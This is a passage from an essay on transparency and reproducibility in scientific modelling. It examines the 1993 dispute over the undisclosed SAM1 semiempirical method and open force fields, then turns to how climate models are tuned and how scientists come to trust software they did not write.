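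Holder replied on 25 June 1993 that Hurst had not read the paper either. He said that it briefly described the method and referred readers to a 1990 doctoral thesis for more, and that the full details would follow. He denied meaning to hide anything and said that Semichem was withholding only its code. He also said that some people's interests were competitive rather than scientific, since Hypercube's software included several of Dewar's earlier methods. Hurst later admitted to a vested interest in disclosure, but said that all scientists shared it.

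Earl Evleth, a chemist in Paris who used AMPAC and liked it, checked Holder's references. His copy of the SAM1 paper had no parameters for carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen or oxygen, and the thesis abstract did not mention SAM1 by name. He suspected that the two together were not enough to reproduce a calculation. Carlo Adamo and Vincenzo Barone, of the University of Naples, added that AMPAC with SAM1 had been on sale for about a year. Chemists could therefore buy the method before any journal had published even a partial account of it.

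The fuller description took much longer than a year. In early 2000, someone asked the list what had become of SAM1, which rarely appeared in the literature. In reply, *SAM1 semiempirical method* (2000) reported that Holder's group was still developing it. The parameters and the main theoretical paper remained unpublished, and AMPAC was still the only program that offered the method. Hurst's worry about reproducing the results turned out to be reasonable, even if his company stood to gain from raising it.

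### Could a chemist rebuild a method from the papers?

Holder had defended SAM1 partly by saying that its predecessors were no better. He claimed that nobody could have programmed MNDO or AM1 correctly from the papers alone, because the developers had accidentally left out certain corrections. Anyone who had succeeded, he said, must have looked at the source code of AMPAC or of MOPAC, a related program.

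Thompson had tried it, and Wieber and Hocquet report that he ran into typing errors, inconsistent units, and values that the developers had taken from other methods without saying so. They treat his difficulties as evidence that the published methods were opaque. But Thompson himself wrote in *MNDO, AM1, PM3, etc.* (1993) that a careful reader could program all three methods without seeing anyone's code, and that the original papers described nearly everything very clearly.

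One of the misprints he found shows what he meant. It was in a formula for the repulsion between the electrons of two atoms. With the symbols slightly simplified, the printed version was

[(R − D₁ + a²]^(−½),

and the correct one is

[(R − D₁ + D₂)² + a²]^(−½),

where R is the distance between the atoms, D₁ and D₂ describe how the charge on each atom is spread out, and a is another quantity calculated from the parameters. The brackets in the printed version do not balance, so the reader can see that something is missing. Someone who knows the theory can then work out what it must be.

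A misprinted parameter is more dangerous because readers can't use theory to correct it. If a paper gives a fitted value as 1.87 instead of 1.78, nothing on the page looks wrong. Henry Rzepa, a chemist at Imperial College London, recalled in *SAM1 reference, AM1 reference?* (1993) that people had copied published parameters into their programs in the wrong units, and that several papers on phosphorus included results obtained this way.

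Rzepa also told a story about MINDO/3, a forerunner of MNDO. To save time, its programmers had calculated certain single-atom energies once, from other quantities in the method, and stored the results. The MNDO team later discovered that several of the stored numbers were far from correct. After that, people treated them as additional parameters, presumably because the rest of the method had been fitted with the wrong numbers in place. A chemist who followed the equations correctly would then get different results from the official program. Rzepa was not sure anyone had ever mentioned this in print.

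Evleth described the most troubling case in *Refereeing Semiempirical Papers* (1993). A manuscript reported AM1 calculations on sulphur compounds, but the writers had used a version of AMPAC older than the AM1 parameters for sulphur, so the calculations should have been impossible. Evleth rejected the paper and told the writers to ask Dewar. Early versions of AMPAC that lacked AM1 values for sulphur had used the MNDO values instead, without telling the user. The writers had already published several papers based on this mixture of parameters and had to explain this to their readers. Later versions of AMPAC did not mix parameters.

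Some programs mix parameters openly. AM1 uses different values for boron depending on the neighboring element, which the package Gaussian does not support, according to LMU Munich's course page *Semiempirical Methods*. If a user requests an AM1 calculation on a boron compound anyway, Gaussian combines AM1 and MNDO parameters, but lists the source of each element's values in its output. The result may be just as unreliable as if the mixing were hidden, but a user who reads the output can find out why.

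Evleth used AMPAC anyway and thought it worth the money. He wrote that many people who did such calculations accepted that these were "voo-doo quantum mechanics and one has to go to the right witchdoctor."

Even an open method can be hard to rebuild. In *missing mopac parameters* (2011), a developer who was adding a method of this family to another program found more parameters in MOPAC's file than in the published tables. The extra numbers were not secret or separately fitted, since they can be calculated from the others. One of them, DD, is

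DD = (5/√3) × (4·ZS·ZP)^(5/2) / (ZS + ZP)⁶,

where ZS and ZP are published parameters that control how far two kinds of electron cloud extend from the atom. If both are 1.8, DD is about 0.80. But the developer had to find this formula in an MNDO paper from the 1970s, and needed several emails from James Stewart, MOPAC's creator, to finish the job.

### Where does the science end and the code begin?

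The argument soon spread from SAM1 to molecular mechanics. Hypercube had programmed several force fields from the literature, and Hurst reported on 29 June that the published descriptions varied in quality. Papers often omitted the rules for assigning atom types or electric charges. For CHARMM, a force field for proteins, people usually cited a thesis that contained only part of a widely used set of parameters, and nobody had published the rest. According to Hurst, Norman Allinger, who created the force field MM2, had admitted that the program itself was the only complete specification. Joe Leonard, who was adding MM2 and its successor MM3 to a package called SPARTAN, was able to work from the published literature, although he spent many sessions accounting for differences between his results and the published ones.

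Hurst proposed to separate "science" from "code". By science he meant everything a researcher needs to reproduce the numbers, including the equations and fitted parameters, and he thought scientists must publish all of it. Code also includes the user interface and the programming tricks that make the calculation fast, which he thought companies could keep secret. On this view, Gaussian's results belonged in journals because its methods were public, even if some of its code was secret.

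Renzo Balducci, of the University of Texas, completely disagreed. A program has to find the rings in a molecule, for example, and there is no standard mathematical notation for this, so anyone describing the method has to explain how the program represents atoms and bonds. Balducci considered a clever algorithm as much a scientific achievement as a new equation, though he did not argue that every paper should print its code, which he thought would clutter most of them.

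His example applies to parameters too, because a force field may assign a different atom type to a carbon in a ring, and the rule for detecting rings then determines which parameters the carbon gets. Two programs with identical parameter tables could still give different energies if they detect rings differently. By Hurst's definition this rule belongs to the science, because a researcher needs it to reproduce the numbers. His distinction still seems useful as a standard for what to publish, but a developer can't always apply it by separating the equations from the program.

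In *full disclosure of methods* (1993), Douglas Smith of the University of Toledo wrote that everyone accepted reproducibility as a basic rule of science but few followed it. Many people had added parameters to MM2 for special molecules, often without giving the changes in their papers. Smith blamed the problem partly on commercial secrecy and partly on naive users who treated programs as black boxes. He also pointed out that industrial customers could pay for the source code of MacroModel, a package that included MM2, while academics like him received only binaries. He asked whether his results were less acceptable because he could not see the exact method, or whether the industrial results were less acceptable because the users might have altered it.

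Wieber and Hocquet also quote Smith asking, in the same post, who had ever said that chemists must reveal all their secrets. The quotation makes him seem more hostile to disclosure than he was. Two days later, in reply to Alain St-Amant, of the University of California, San Francisco, Smith explained that he had meant programming techniques that make a program more efficient without affecting its results. He agreed that developers should disclose anything that does affect the results. But a developer may be wrong about which techniques do. The Berkeley group's method of swapping velocities in supercooled water was meant only to save time, but it changed the results.

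On 1 July, Andrew Fernandes, a student at the University of Waterloo, objected that disclosure would not solve the problem. In *reproducibility, codes, and distribution* (1993), he gave the example of Gaussian 92, which he said was about 350,000 lines long. He doubted that anyone with the source code would want to read it all to check that the program did what it was supposed to do. At one line every ten seconds, that would take almost a thousand hours. Fernandes wanted developers to formally verify their programs and to write them in parts that people could check separately, though he admitted that this was not easy.

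### Why companies kept their code

Holder had explained his policy to Adamo and Barone in emails in September 1992, which they forwarded to the list. AMPAC with its graphical interface cost universities $800, without the source code. Barone objected that theoretical chemists often needed to adapt programs, and that their changes also helped the original developers. He accepted that Semichem should protect its commercial rights, but thought this applied at most to the graphical part.

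Holder answered that the source code was Semichem's product, and that if it leaked and people copied it, the company would probably be finished. He would share it with developers only for particular purposes, case by case. He also argued on scientific grounds that "homegrown" modifications often wasted people's time, and he wanted to keep one official version. This second reason has some merit, since Smith had described altered versions of MM2 of the kind Holder was trying to prevent.

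According to Wieber and Hocquet, companies also argued that buying software left chemists more time for chemistry and that sales paid for further development. Evleth added that if a commercial program was wrong, the user could blame somebody else.

Commercial pressure also encouraged secrecy. Hocquet and Wieber (2017), in *Only the Initiates Will Have the Secrets Revealed*, describe how American universities in the 1980s began to treat research as something to patent and sell. The pharmaceutical industry, which hoped that modelling would make drug discovery cheaper, became an important customer and brought its habits of confidentiality. Before this, many chemists had sent their programs to the Quantum Chemistry Program Exchange, which distributed them "as is".

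Christopher Cramer, of the University of Minnesota, made the boldest defence of closed programs, even though he had helped write AMSOL, whose developers had promised to make everything public. He thought the complaints about SAM1 were "bizarre", and pointed out that chemists routinely publish reactions whose mechanisms nobody understands. If SAM1 had fallen from the sky in a sealed box and usually gave correct answers, Cramer would judge it by how well it predicted reality and use it even before he knew why it worked, though he would want to find out.

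St-Amant answered that a scientist who builds a new instrument is normally willing to let others use it, and that a program costs almost nothing to copy. Cramer's argument also depends on having enough correct answers to compare with. A long list of results like the one in the SAM1 paper allows this comparison for similar molecules. It is less help to a chemist who has an unusual sulphur compound and no measurements, and wants to know whether the program has any proper values for sulphur.

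Some chemistry programs came with their source code. Stewart distributed MOPAC this way through the Quantum Chemistry Program Exchange. In the same week as the SAM1 announcement, he told the list that MOPAC 7 was in the public domain, but that anyone who wanted the more polished MOPAC 93 had to sign an agreement not to pass it on. AMBER, a package for simulating proteins and DNA, also included its source code. Commercial secrecy mattered most to people who could not buy AMPAC. Evleth was concerned about scientists in poor countries, and about those in countries under American embargoes, who could not legally obtain the program.

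### Four layers of opacity

Wieber and Hocquet identify four layers of opacity in the dispute. The first is the parameters themselves, which exist in many versions and may be unpublished. The second is that programmers build the parameters into the code, so a printed table does not fully describe the method. The third is the program's complexity, which may make it hard to understand even if everyone can read it. The fourth is licensing, which determines who may inspect the program. These layers can combine. An academic user of MacroModel had only the binary, so could not inspect the parameters or how the program applied them, and would still have had a very long program to understand if the company had released the source.

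Gustavo Mercier, a chemist on the list from Cornell's medical school, suggested a way to address the second layer without changing the fourth. Developers could keep the parameters in separate tables that the program reads when it starts, instead of "hardwiring" them into the code. Users could then inspect the values or try their own while the company kept its program secret. This would have answered many of the complaints about SAM1, but it would not have shown which atoms received which values, since the rules for that could stay inside the program.

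Hasse and Lenhard doubt that "black box" and "opacity" describe the trouble with parameters, because modellers can often read every value, and the values are not self-contained but depend on one another and on the data used to fit them. In 1982, Allinger and his colleague Ulrich Burkert had already acknowledged that molecular mechanics always assumes that values from simple compounds will suit similar ones, and that nobody can prove this.

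The two accounts partly agree. Hasse and Lenhard cite Wieber and Hocquet with approval, and they also say that convenient software packages have made models more opaque to their users.

Evleth's sulphur case involves both problems. Users of AMPAC did not know that the program had taken values from MNDO, which is a failure of access. If AMPAC had printed the source of each value, as Gaussian does for boron, they would have known, but they still could not have said how large an error the mixture caused. Dewar's group had fitted MNDO's sulphur values to work with MNDO's equations and its values for other elements, and AM1 had changed both.

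Transparency, as defined here, requires understanding as well as access, so a parameter is opaque to a chemist who can read its value but cannot tell what it depends on. Wieber and Hocquet are right to speak of opacity, but their four layers mostly describe obstacles to seeing and checking the parameters. They mention that values from one force field do not suit another, but do not make this a separate layer. Hasse and Lenhard better explain why it happens. A fifth layer, covering how parameters depend on each other and on the fitting data, would combine the two accounts.

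### Force fields without atom types

The Open Force Field Initiative, a collaboration between academic groups and pharmaceutical companies, has since tried to make force fields open from the start. It publishes its parameters, the data and code used to fit them, and its software under licences that let anyone use and change them.

It has also abandoned atom types. In 2018, David Mobley and colleagues, several of whom went on to lead the initiative, described a format called SMIRNOFF, in which each parameter is paired with a chemical pattern, such as "a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen". The program searches the molecule for these patterns and assigns the parameters directly. Bonds, angles and twists each have their own list of patterns, so a modeller who needs a new kind of twist can add one line without inventing an atom type, which would also require new bond and angle parameters.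 A test version needed about 300 lines of parameters, while GAFF, a widely used older force field, needed thousands. The test version covered almost all of five million drug-like molecules and was about as accurate as GAFF for the properties the team tested, such as how readily small molecules dissolve in water.

General patterns come first in each list, and more specific ones override them. Missing values are rare because a general pattern usually applies when no specific one does, though the general value may be a poor one. It can still be unclear whether a value was fitted for this purpose or merely fills a gap, but the user can now see which pattern the program chose and look up the data behind it.

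In 2021, the initiative released Sage, version 2.0.0 of its force field for small molecules. The developers fitted it to quantum calculations and to measurements of liquid mixtures, and published the data with instructions for repeating the fit. Sage matched quantum calculations of molecules' shapes and energies more closely than the initiative's earlier force field, Parsley, and better predicted several measured properties of liquids. Its predictions of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, which matter most to the companies, were about as accurate as those of earlier force fields. In these tests, openness did not make the force field less accurate.

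This removes the licensing barrier, one of Wieber and Hocquet's four layers, and makes the parameters available, with a version number that a paper can cite. It also removes most of the second layer, because the parameters and the rules for assigning them are in a text file outside the program, much as Mercier had suggested. The complexity of the software remains. A chemist can read the file in an afternoon, but the programs that interpret it and run the simulation are far longer, and few users will check them.

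Sage's parameters still depend on one another. If a chemist changes the stiffness of one bond, the best values for nearby angles and twists may change too. The chemist can now repeat the fit to find out, given enough computing time and skill. A user of SAM1 in 1993 could not, because neither the values nor the fitting procedure was available.

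## Can the parts of a tuned climate model be judged separately?

A chemist with enough computing time can repeat the fit behind a force field such as Sage, but climate modellers would find this much harder. A global climate model joins an atmosphere to an ocean, land and sea ice. After a change, the simulated ocean may need hundreds or thousands of model years to settle, which can take months to run. Modellers therefore adjust a few parameters until the whole model produces a reasonable climate. Afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether one part is good or merely compensates for errors in the others.

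### Why clouds need formulas of their own

Climate models solve the equations of fluid motion on a grid whose points are typically 25 to 300 kilometres apart (Hourdin, Mauritsen et al., 2017, *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*). Modellers mostly agree about this part of the model. But the grid is too coarse for many clouds and for convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces them, so both need parameterisations.

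Stevens, Giorgetta and colleagues (2013), in *Atmospheric component of the MPI-M Earth System Model*, describe a fairly simple formula for cloud cover in ECHAM6, the atmosphere model of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. If h is the average relative humidity in a box and c is the humidity at which clouds begin to form, clouds cover a fraction

f = 1 − √[(1 − h)/(1 − c)]

of the box. Near the ground, c is 0.9, so at a humidity of 0.95 clouds cover 29 per cent of the box. If c were 0.8, they would cover 50 per cent. The idea is reasonable, because a box that is damp on average probably contains some saturated patches. But c describes a whole box of air rather than any particular cloud, so nobody can simply measure it.

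Small errors in such formulas can have large effects on the simulated temperature. Clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, and on balance they cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre. Hourdin and colleagues point out that a change of 1 watt per square metre in the energy balance typically shifts a model's surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. A 5 per cent error in the cooling effect of clouds can therefore change the simulated temperature by about as much as the planet warmed in the twentieth century.

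### Tuning the Hamburg model

Modellers usually tune in stages. They may first adjust a single parameterisation in a model of one column of air. Next they tune the atmosphere by itself, using observed sea temperatures, and finally connect it to the ocean and check whether the simulated climate is about as warm as the real one. Hourdin and colleagues report a 2014 survey in which 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjusted parameters to get the properties they wanted. The target most of them (70 per cent) called decisive was the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight and radiates almost as much back to space. The difference, probably about 0.5 watts, mostly warms the ocean.

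Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues (2012), in *Tuning the climate of a global model*, explained how they did this in Hamburg. They used eight parameters for clouds:

- the amount of air that convective clouds carry past the height at which it stops being buoyant;
- the rates at which shallow and deep convective clouds mix with the air around them;
- the rates at which water turns to rain in convective clouds and in layered clouds;
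- the evenness of liquid clouds and of ice clouds;
- the speed at which ice particles fall.

If a modeller makes cloud ice fall faster, fewer ice clouds remain, so the simulated planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat. Some parameter values also change with the model's grid. Stevens and colleagues set the parameter for turning convective cloud water into rain to 2.0 in the three coarser versions of ECHAM6 and to 1.3 in the two finest. Real clouds are the same in every case, so the value must be partly a property of the grid.

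Mauritsen and colleagues found considerable ambiguity in the choice of parameters. They built three versions of their model with different settings, all of which gave a plausible climate. They then compared the versions' climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles, and found that the settings affected it less than they had expected. This was reassuring because it suggested that one of the model's most important predictions did not depend much on who had tuned it.

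### A correction that doubled the predicted warming

The reassuring result depended on mistakes in the program. While evaluating ECHAM6, the Hamburg team discovered several errors, some older than this version of the model. One made the program produce too many boxes that were either completely clear or completely overcast. According to Stevens and colleagues, this error changed the energy balance by as much as 15 watts per square metre, or three quarters of the net cooling effect of all clouds. Tuning had hidden the error because the team had adjusted other parameters until the balance came out right.

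The team finished correcting the errors in 2013 and soon found that the climate sensitivity had doubled, from about 3.5 to about 7 °C. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner 2020) explains that low clouds over the tropics now disappeared quickly as the climate warmed, which let in more sunlight. Making shallow clouds mix ten times faster with the surrounding air removed most of the increase in sensitivity. This mixing rate was one of the eight parameters from 2012. The usual tuning parameters had seemed to have little effect on sensitivity while the program contained the errors, but after the corrections this one had a very large effect.

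A model with a sensitivity of 7 °C would have warmed far too much over the twentieth century. The team did not want to put the errors back, so they decided to tune the sensitivity down to about 3 °C. The standard way of measuring it takes weeks or months, so they used a shortcut. They ran the atmosphere for ten years with observed sea temperatures, and again with the sea 4 °C warmer. If the energy balance changes by ΔN when the temperature changes by ΔT, the feedback parameter is

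λ = ΔN/ΔT.

It is negative, because a warmer planet loses more heat, and a value closer to zero means a more sensitive climate. The team estimated the sensitivity of each new version as

3.5 °C × λ(old)/λ(new).

In the corrected model, λ was half as large as before, which gave 7 °C. Both runs fitted into one night.

Reaching the target still took many attempts. One version had a sensitivity of nearly 5 °C, and a later one had thin sea ice and too little rain over tropical land. Lowering the humidity threshold for clouds reduced the sensitivity but also dried out tropical land, and Mauritsen and Roeckner could not explain how. Increasing the ice in clouds also reduced the sensitivity, but ice clouds reflect less sunlight than liquid ones, so the Arctic absorbed more sunlight in summer and lost sea ice. A change to the formula for low clouds finally gave an acceptable compromise, with a sensitivity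 of 2.8 °C. In 100 simulations of the period since 1850, the average warming followed the observed record very well.

### Two ways to match the same century

The team could also have matched the record without lowering the sensitivity. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, cool it by an uncertain amount. A modeller whose model is too sensitive can compensate by making the aerosols cool more, which reduces the forcing, the combined effect of the gases and aerosols on the energy balance.

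Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that models whose sensitivities differed by a factor of almost three all reproduced the observed warming. Their total forcing differed by a factor of two and was smaller in the more sensitive models. Most of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold.

A formula that Hourdin and colleagues give shows why this works. For a gradually increasing forcing F, the warming is roughly

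ΔT ≈ F/(κ − λ),

where κ describes how quickly the deep ocean takes up heat. The table applies it to two imaginary models with realistic values of κ and λ. Forcings are in watts per square metre, and κ and λ are in watts per square metre per degree.

| | More sensitive model | Less sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback parameter λ | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Ocean heat uptake κ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Greenhouse forcing so far | 2.7 | 2.7 |
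| Aerosol forcing so far | −1.34 | −0.66 |
| Warming so far | 0.85 °C | 0.85 °C |
| Further warming from 3 more watts of greenhouse forcing | 1.9 °C | 1.25 °C |

Both models match the past exactly, but one predicts 50% more warming than the other. The difference matters because greenhouse gases will probably dominate future forcing, while clean-air rules limit aerosols.

The pairing of values that Kiehl found may not have been deliberate, since a team may stop changing a parameter once the match looks good. For a long time, the Hamburg team left out the effect of aerosols on clouds, partly because the simulated warming seemed reasonable without it. Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge that such decisions are hard to distinguish from tuning.

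The pattern was less clear in the next generation of models, known as CMIP5 after the international project that compares them. The climate modeller Isaac Held has been quoted as saying that all models have been tuned to the twentieth-century record. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, objected that warming over the century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C in these models, far too wide a range if they had all been tuned precisely to the record. This is a good argument against precise tuning, but looser tuning could still have narrowed the range.

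The timing of the warming can also reveal compensation by aerosols. Mauritsen and Roeckner tested this with a model that has only two layers, the surface and the deep ocean. With a sensitivity of 7 °C, it warmed about 0.5 °C too much. Strengthening the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the total but made the period from the 1960s to the early 2000s too cold, because aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and changed little afterwards, while greenhouse warming kept increasing. Several very sensitive models in the following generation, CMIP6, have the same fault.

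### Does evidence apply only to the whole model?

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that complex simulation models face confirmation holism, in which evidence tests only the whole model, as in Duhem's problem. They think this makes it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to understand a climate model by analysing it. They also expect that the forecasts of different models will not converge.

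Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, develops the argument from a parable by the economist Herbert Simon. Two watchmakers build watches with 1,000 parts. One assembles units of ten parts and then joins the units, while the other adds one part at a time. Whenever the telephone rings, unfinished work falls apart, so only the first watchmaker prospers. The units can also be understood and changed more or less independently, which is what people want from modules in a computer program.

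Lenhard thinks that simulation models tend to lose this advantage through tuning and kludging. Tuning makes parameters in different modules depend on one another, much as fitting does within a force field. Kludging means making ad hoc repairs. Lenhard visited chemical engineers whose model included a proprietary program that they could not inspect and knew to be badly written. They changed their own code until the combination gave the expected results. The changes had no theoretical justification, and a later reader would have trouble working out their purpose.

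In the 2016 draft, Lenhard claims that modularity erodes "for systematic methodological reasons". In the abstract of the published version, *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), he says more cautiously that modularity "tends to degenerate". This wording fits the Hamburg case better. The effect of the mixing rate depended on errors elsewhere in the program, as a holist would expect, but the team also traced the doubled sensitivity back to low tropical clouds and found a parameter that controlled them.

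Other modellers have made similar progress. Many CMIP6 models were more sensitive than their predecessors, and Mark Zelinka and colleagues attributed much of the increase to clouds over the Southern Ocean, as RealClimate (2020) reports. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) asks whether holism prevents scientists from repairing such models piece by piece. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) suggests that scientists' success at finding errors reflects a working knowledge of their models that they cannot fully put into words. He recommends that they state in advance which errors they expect and compile a list of known ones. So Lenhard and Winsberg seem right that the task is difficult, but they go too far in calling it impossible.

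### Would better programming help?

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, blames both holism and opacity on poor software engineering. A kludge early in a project creates "technical debt", meaning that the shortcut leads to errors and extra maintenance later. Lenhard accepts that scientists could in principle write clean code, but he thinks deadlines and changing requirements usually prevent it.

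The Hamburg errors partly support Newman. Nature conserves energy and water, so a programmer can test a module by checking that it conserves them too. The team found several of the errors this way, using a single column of air. Running such tests routinely might have revealed the errors years earlier, before anyone tuned the model to compensate for them.

But clean code does not separate parts that modellers tuned together. Older versions of the Hamburg model assumed that the ocean reflects 7 per cent of sunlight everywhere, which was too much in the tropics. This partly made up for a shortage of low clouds there, so the total reflected sunlight looked better than it should have. When the developers improved the ocean formula in ECHAM6, the shortage became more obvious. The two errors would still have partly offset each other if the ocean surface and the clouds had been in separate, well-documented,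 bug-free modules.

Climate modellers divide much of their work into modules. *Inside the CESM Factory* (Hannay and Medeiros, 2025) describes how working groups spent about five years building the components of the American model CESM2. Yet its developers also adjusted the effect of aerosols on clouds to match the temperature record, which contributed to the model's high climate sensitivity.

Separate measurements help more than separate modules in judging the parts of a tuned model. Satellites can measure reflected sunlight where the sky is clear, which tests the model's ocean surface separately from its clouds. They can also measure cloud cover directly. Over part of the southeast Pacific, low clouds cover nearly 80 per cent of the ocean, but only about 30 per cent in ECHAM6, according to Stevens and colleagues. A modeller can conclude that ECHAM6 represents these clouds badly, even if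 its global energy balance is good.

A setting that improves the whole model can still conflict with measurements. In *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy built two alternative versions of CM3, another American model, with different cloud parameters. One reproduced twentieth-century warming more realistically than the original, but Hourdin and colleagues note that its cloud droplets turned to rain at a smaller size than observations support.

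Many parameters have no such measurement, and modellers are unlikely to give up tuning the whole model. They need the global energy balance to be right to within a few tenths of a watt per square metre. To save computing time, they often skip the radiation calculation at some time steps, which can cause errors of several watts. Even if every cloud parameter came from good measurements, modellers would still have to adjust something at the end. Hourdin and colleagues accept that this will probably make some errors compensate for others, and consider it desirable in current models.

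### Can data used for tuning also support a model?

In the 2014 survey, 35 per cent of modellers rated twentieth-century warming as a very important or decisive target, and 30 per cent would not consider it at all during development. Some modellers want to keep the temperature record as an independent test, while others think ignoring such valuable data would be wasteful.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued in 2013 that the same data can properly be used both to tune a model and to test it. They used Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis made the evidence probable. Suppose two cloud schemes each have ten equally plausible settings, and the observed warming is reproduced by one setting of scheme A and five of scheme B. Modellers could tune either scheme to match the record. But before tuning, the probability of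 a match was 1/10 for A and 5/10 for B, so the record favours B by five to one, even though modellers also used it to choose the setting.

Mathias Frisch replied in 2015 that a successful prediction can still support a model more strongly than a match obtained by tuning. In the example, a reader who sees only the tuned versions of A and B has no reason to prefer either, because both match. If the modellers had fixed the settings without looking at the record, a match would have been stronger evidence for either model, especially A.

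These positions conflict less than they first appear to. Steele and Werndl's calculation is sound, but it requires knowing how many settings failed, and modelling centres seldom publish this. Mauritsen and Roeckner do report one such failure, which is that they never managed to get their model's sensitivity much below 3 °C. They also suspect, on only anecdotal evidence, that other centres may have quietly discarded very sensitive models. Their own model's match with the total warming is weak evidence that its clouds are right, because the team adjusted the clouds to get that match. Simulating a very different climate, such as the last ice age, would be a stronger test.

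### Records, ensembles and automatic tuning

Publishing tuning decisions is the easiest remedy. CMIP5 did not require modelling centres to document them. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers saw tuning as "an unavoidable but dirty part of climate modeling", and perhaps feared that people who reject climate science would exploit the details. They asked centres to report their targets, how they achieved the energy balance, whether they used the temperature record, and which parameters they had to push to their limits. Mauritsen and Roeckner went further and published their notes on individual experiments. Such records reduce opacity because nobody can recover this history from the code alone. But they leave out decisions that nobody recognised as tuning, and they can't show how much of a parameter's value compensates for an unknown error.

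Centres usually contribute one version of a model to international comparisons, or a few at most, although other settings might simulate the climate equally well. Ensembles with varied parameters help with this problem, because modellers run many versions and see how the results change. Recent ensembles have varied 30 parameters in a French atmosphere model and 45 in an American one. Such ensembles reduce opacity in Beisbart's sense, since modellers learn how changes in the causes affect the outcome. However, all the versions share the same formulas and the same bugs. The three Hamburg versions of 2012 all contained the cloud error, so their similar sensitivities gave false reassurance.

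Most centres still tune by hand, but statisticians have developed automatic methods. Since a climate model is slow to run, they often train a fast statistical substitute, called an emulator, on a limited number of runs and use it to predict what other settings would give. In a method called history matching, they then rule out settings that are clearly bad instead of looking for the best one. If z is the observed value and m is the emulator's prediction, a common measure of implausibility is

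I = |z − m| / √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²),

where the three terms under the root are the uncertainties of the measurement, the emulator and the climate model itself. Modellers usually reject a setting if I is above 3.

Suppose the planet absorbs 240 watts per square metre of sunlight and the emulator predicts 252 for some setting. If the first two uncertainties are 2 watts each and the model's own is 1, then I = 12/3 = 4, and the modeller rejects the setting. If the modeller thinks the model's own uncertainty is 4 watts, I falls to about 2.4 and the setting survives. Other people can inspect and repeat this calculation, which is an improvement on an expert's unrecorded choices. But much of the opacity has moved into the model's own uncertainty, which depends on how wrong the model's formulas are. Hourdin and colleagues say this is poorly understood.

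### When a neural network replaces the cloud formula

Some modellers now replace parameterisations with machine-learned components. In NeuralGCM, which Google researchers and colleagues published in 2024, conventional equations describe the large-scale flow of air, and a neural network estimates the effects of clouds and other small processes. The researchers trained the network while it was connected to those equations, so its weights suit that particular model. This avoids separate tuning by hand but makes the parts harder to judge, because the network has no separate formula for convection or rain that a scientist could test or replace.

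In *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2023) want developers of machine-learned models to aim for what they call component-level understanding, the ability to attribute an error to a particular component. Scientists can sometimes do this with conventional climate models, which is partly why they have come to trust them. This view is hard to reconcile with strong holism, since it assumes that scientists can often tell the parts of a tuned model apart.

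Scientists can keep a part separate by training it on detailed simulations of clouds before connecting it to the climate model. They can then test it alone, but it may behave differently once the rest of the model supplies its inputs. In 2025, Arthur Grundner and colleagues used machine learning to find a short equation for cloud cover and put it into the atmosphere model ICON. The equation is short enough for a scientist to read and check against physical knowledge, unlike the weights of a large network. But the team still had to retune the model after adding it, so the tuned values depend partly on the rest of ICON.

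## Do scientists use models as black boxes, and does it do harm?

Many scientists use models as black boxes, and some have published wrong results because of it. But people use the phrase "black box" for several habits, some riskier than others.

Using a model as a black box sometimes means not knowing what is inside it. The chemists who ran AMPAC on sulphur compounds, for example, did not know that the program had borrowed values from another method. At other times, users ignore details that do not matter for their purpose. A chemist who simulates liquid argon can safely ignore how the computer's circuits add two numbers. *Scientists and software* (Ahmed, McInerny and colleagues, 2015) calls ignoring details on purpose "voluntary" black-boxing, as opposed to the involuntary kind.

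People may also not know when a model stops working, even if they know its interior very well. Rahman understood his argon program, but he had to compare its output with experiments to learn that its diffusion rate was too low. A student who has never seen the code can learn the same thing from his paper. Smith complained in 1993 about naive users who treated programs as black boxes, without separating ignorance of how a program works from ignorance of when it stops working, which has a different remedy.

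### How users and developers became different people

According to Hasse and Lenhard, before software packages became common around 1990, a research group normally had its own experts in theory and in software, though not every member was an expert in both. For a paper published in 1984, Martin Neumann of the University of Vienna used a Royal Society grant to visit Edinburgh because his local computers were too slow. Edinburgh had a parallel computer and people who knew how to program it.

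In 1982, Allinger, the creator of MM2, and Burkert predicted that users and developers would become separate groups. This happened across the field in the 1990s. Fast computers by then had many processors working in parallel, and few groups could write good programs for them, so most adopted a package that somebody else had written. According to Hasse and Lenhard, the number of papers a year on molecular dynamics rose from under 100 in 1975 to nearly 20,000 in 2020. Papers on density functional theory, a popular quantum-chemical method, increased similarly. These counts measure how popular the methods became, but not how well the new users understood them.

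Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, studied how scientists and engineers there adopted simulation from the 1980s onwards. In *Simulation and Its Discontents* (2009), she describes older researchers who worried that students trusted programs they could not inspect, and many younger researchers who were comfortable with such programs.

### Why ecologists trust their software

As a doctoral student, the ecologist Lucas Joppa had a similar disagreement with his supervisor about a program he ran, which someone else had written years earlier in a language he did not know. Joppa had read the paper that described the algorithm but had not tried to program it. When his supervisor objected, he replied that he knew the program's author, that a reputable journal had published results from it, and that many others had used it.

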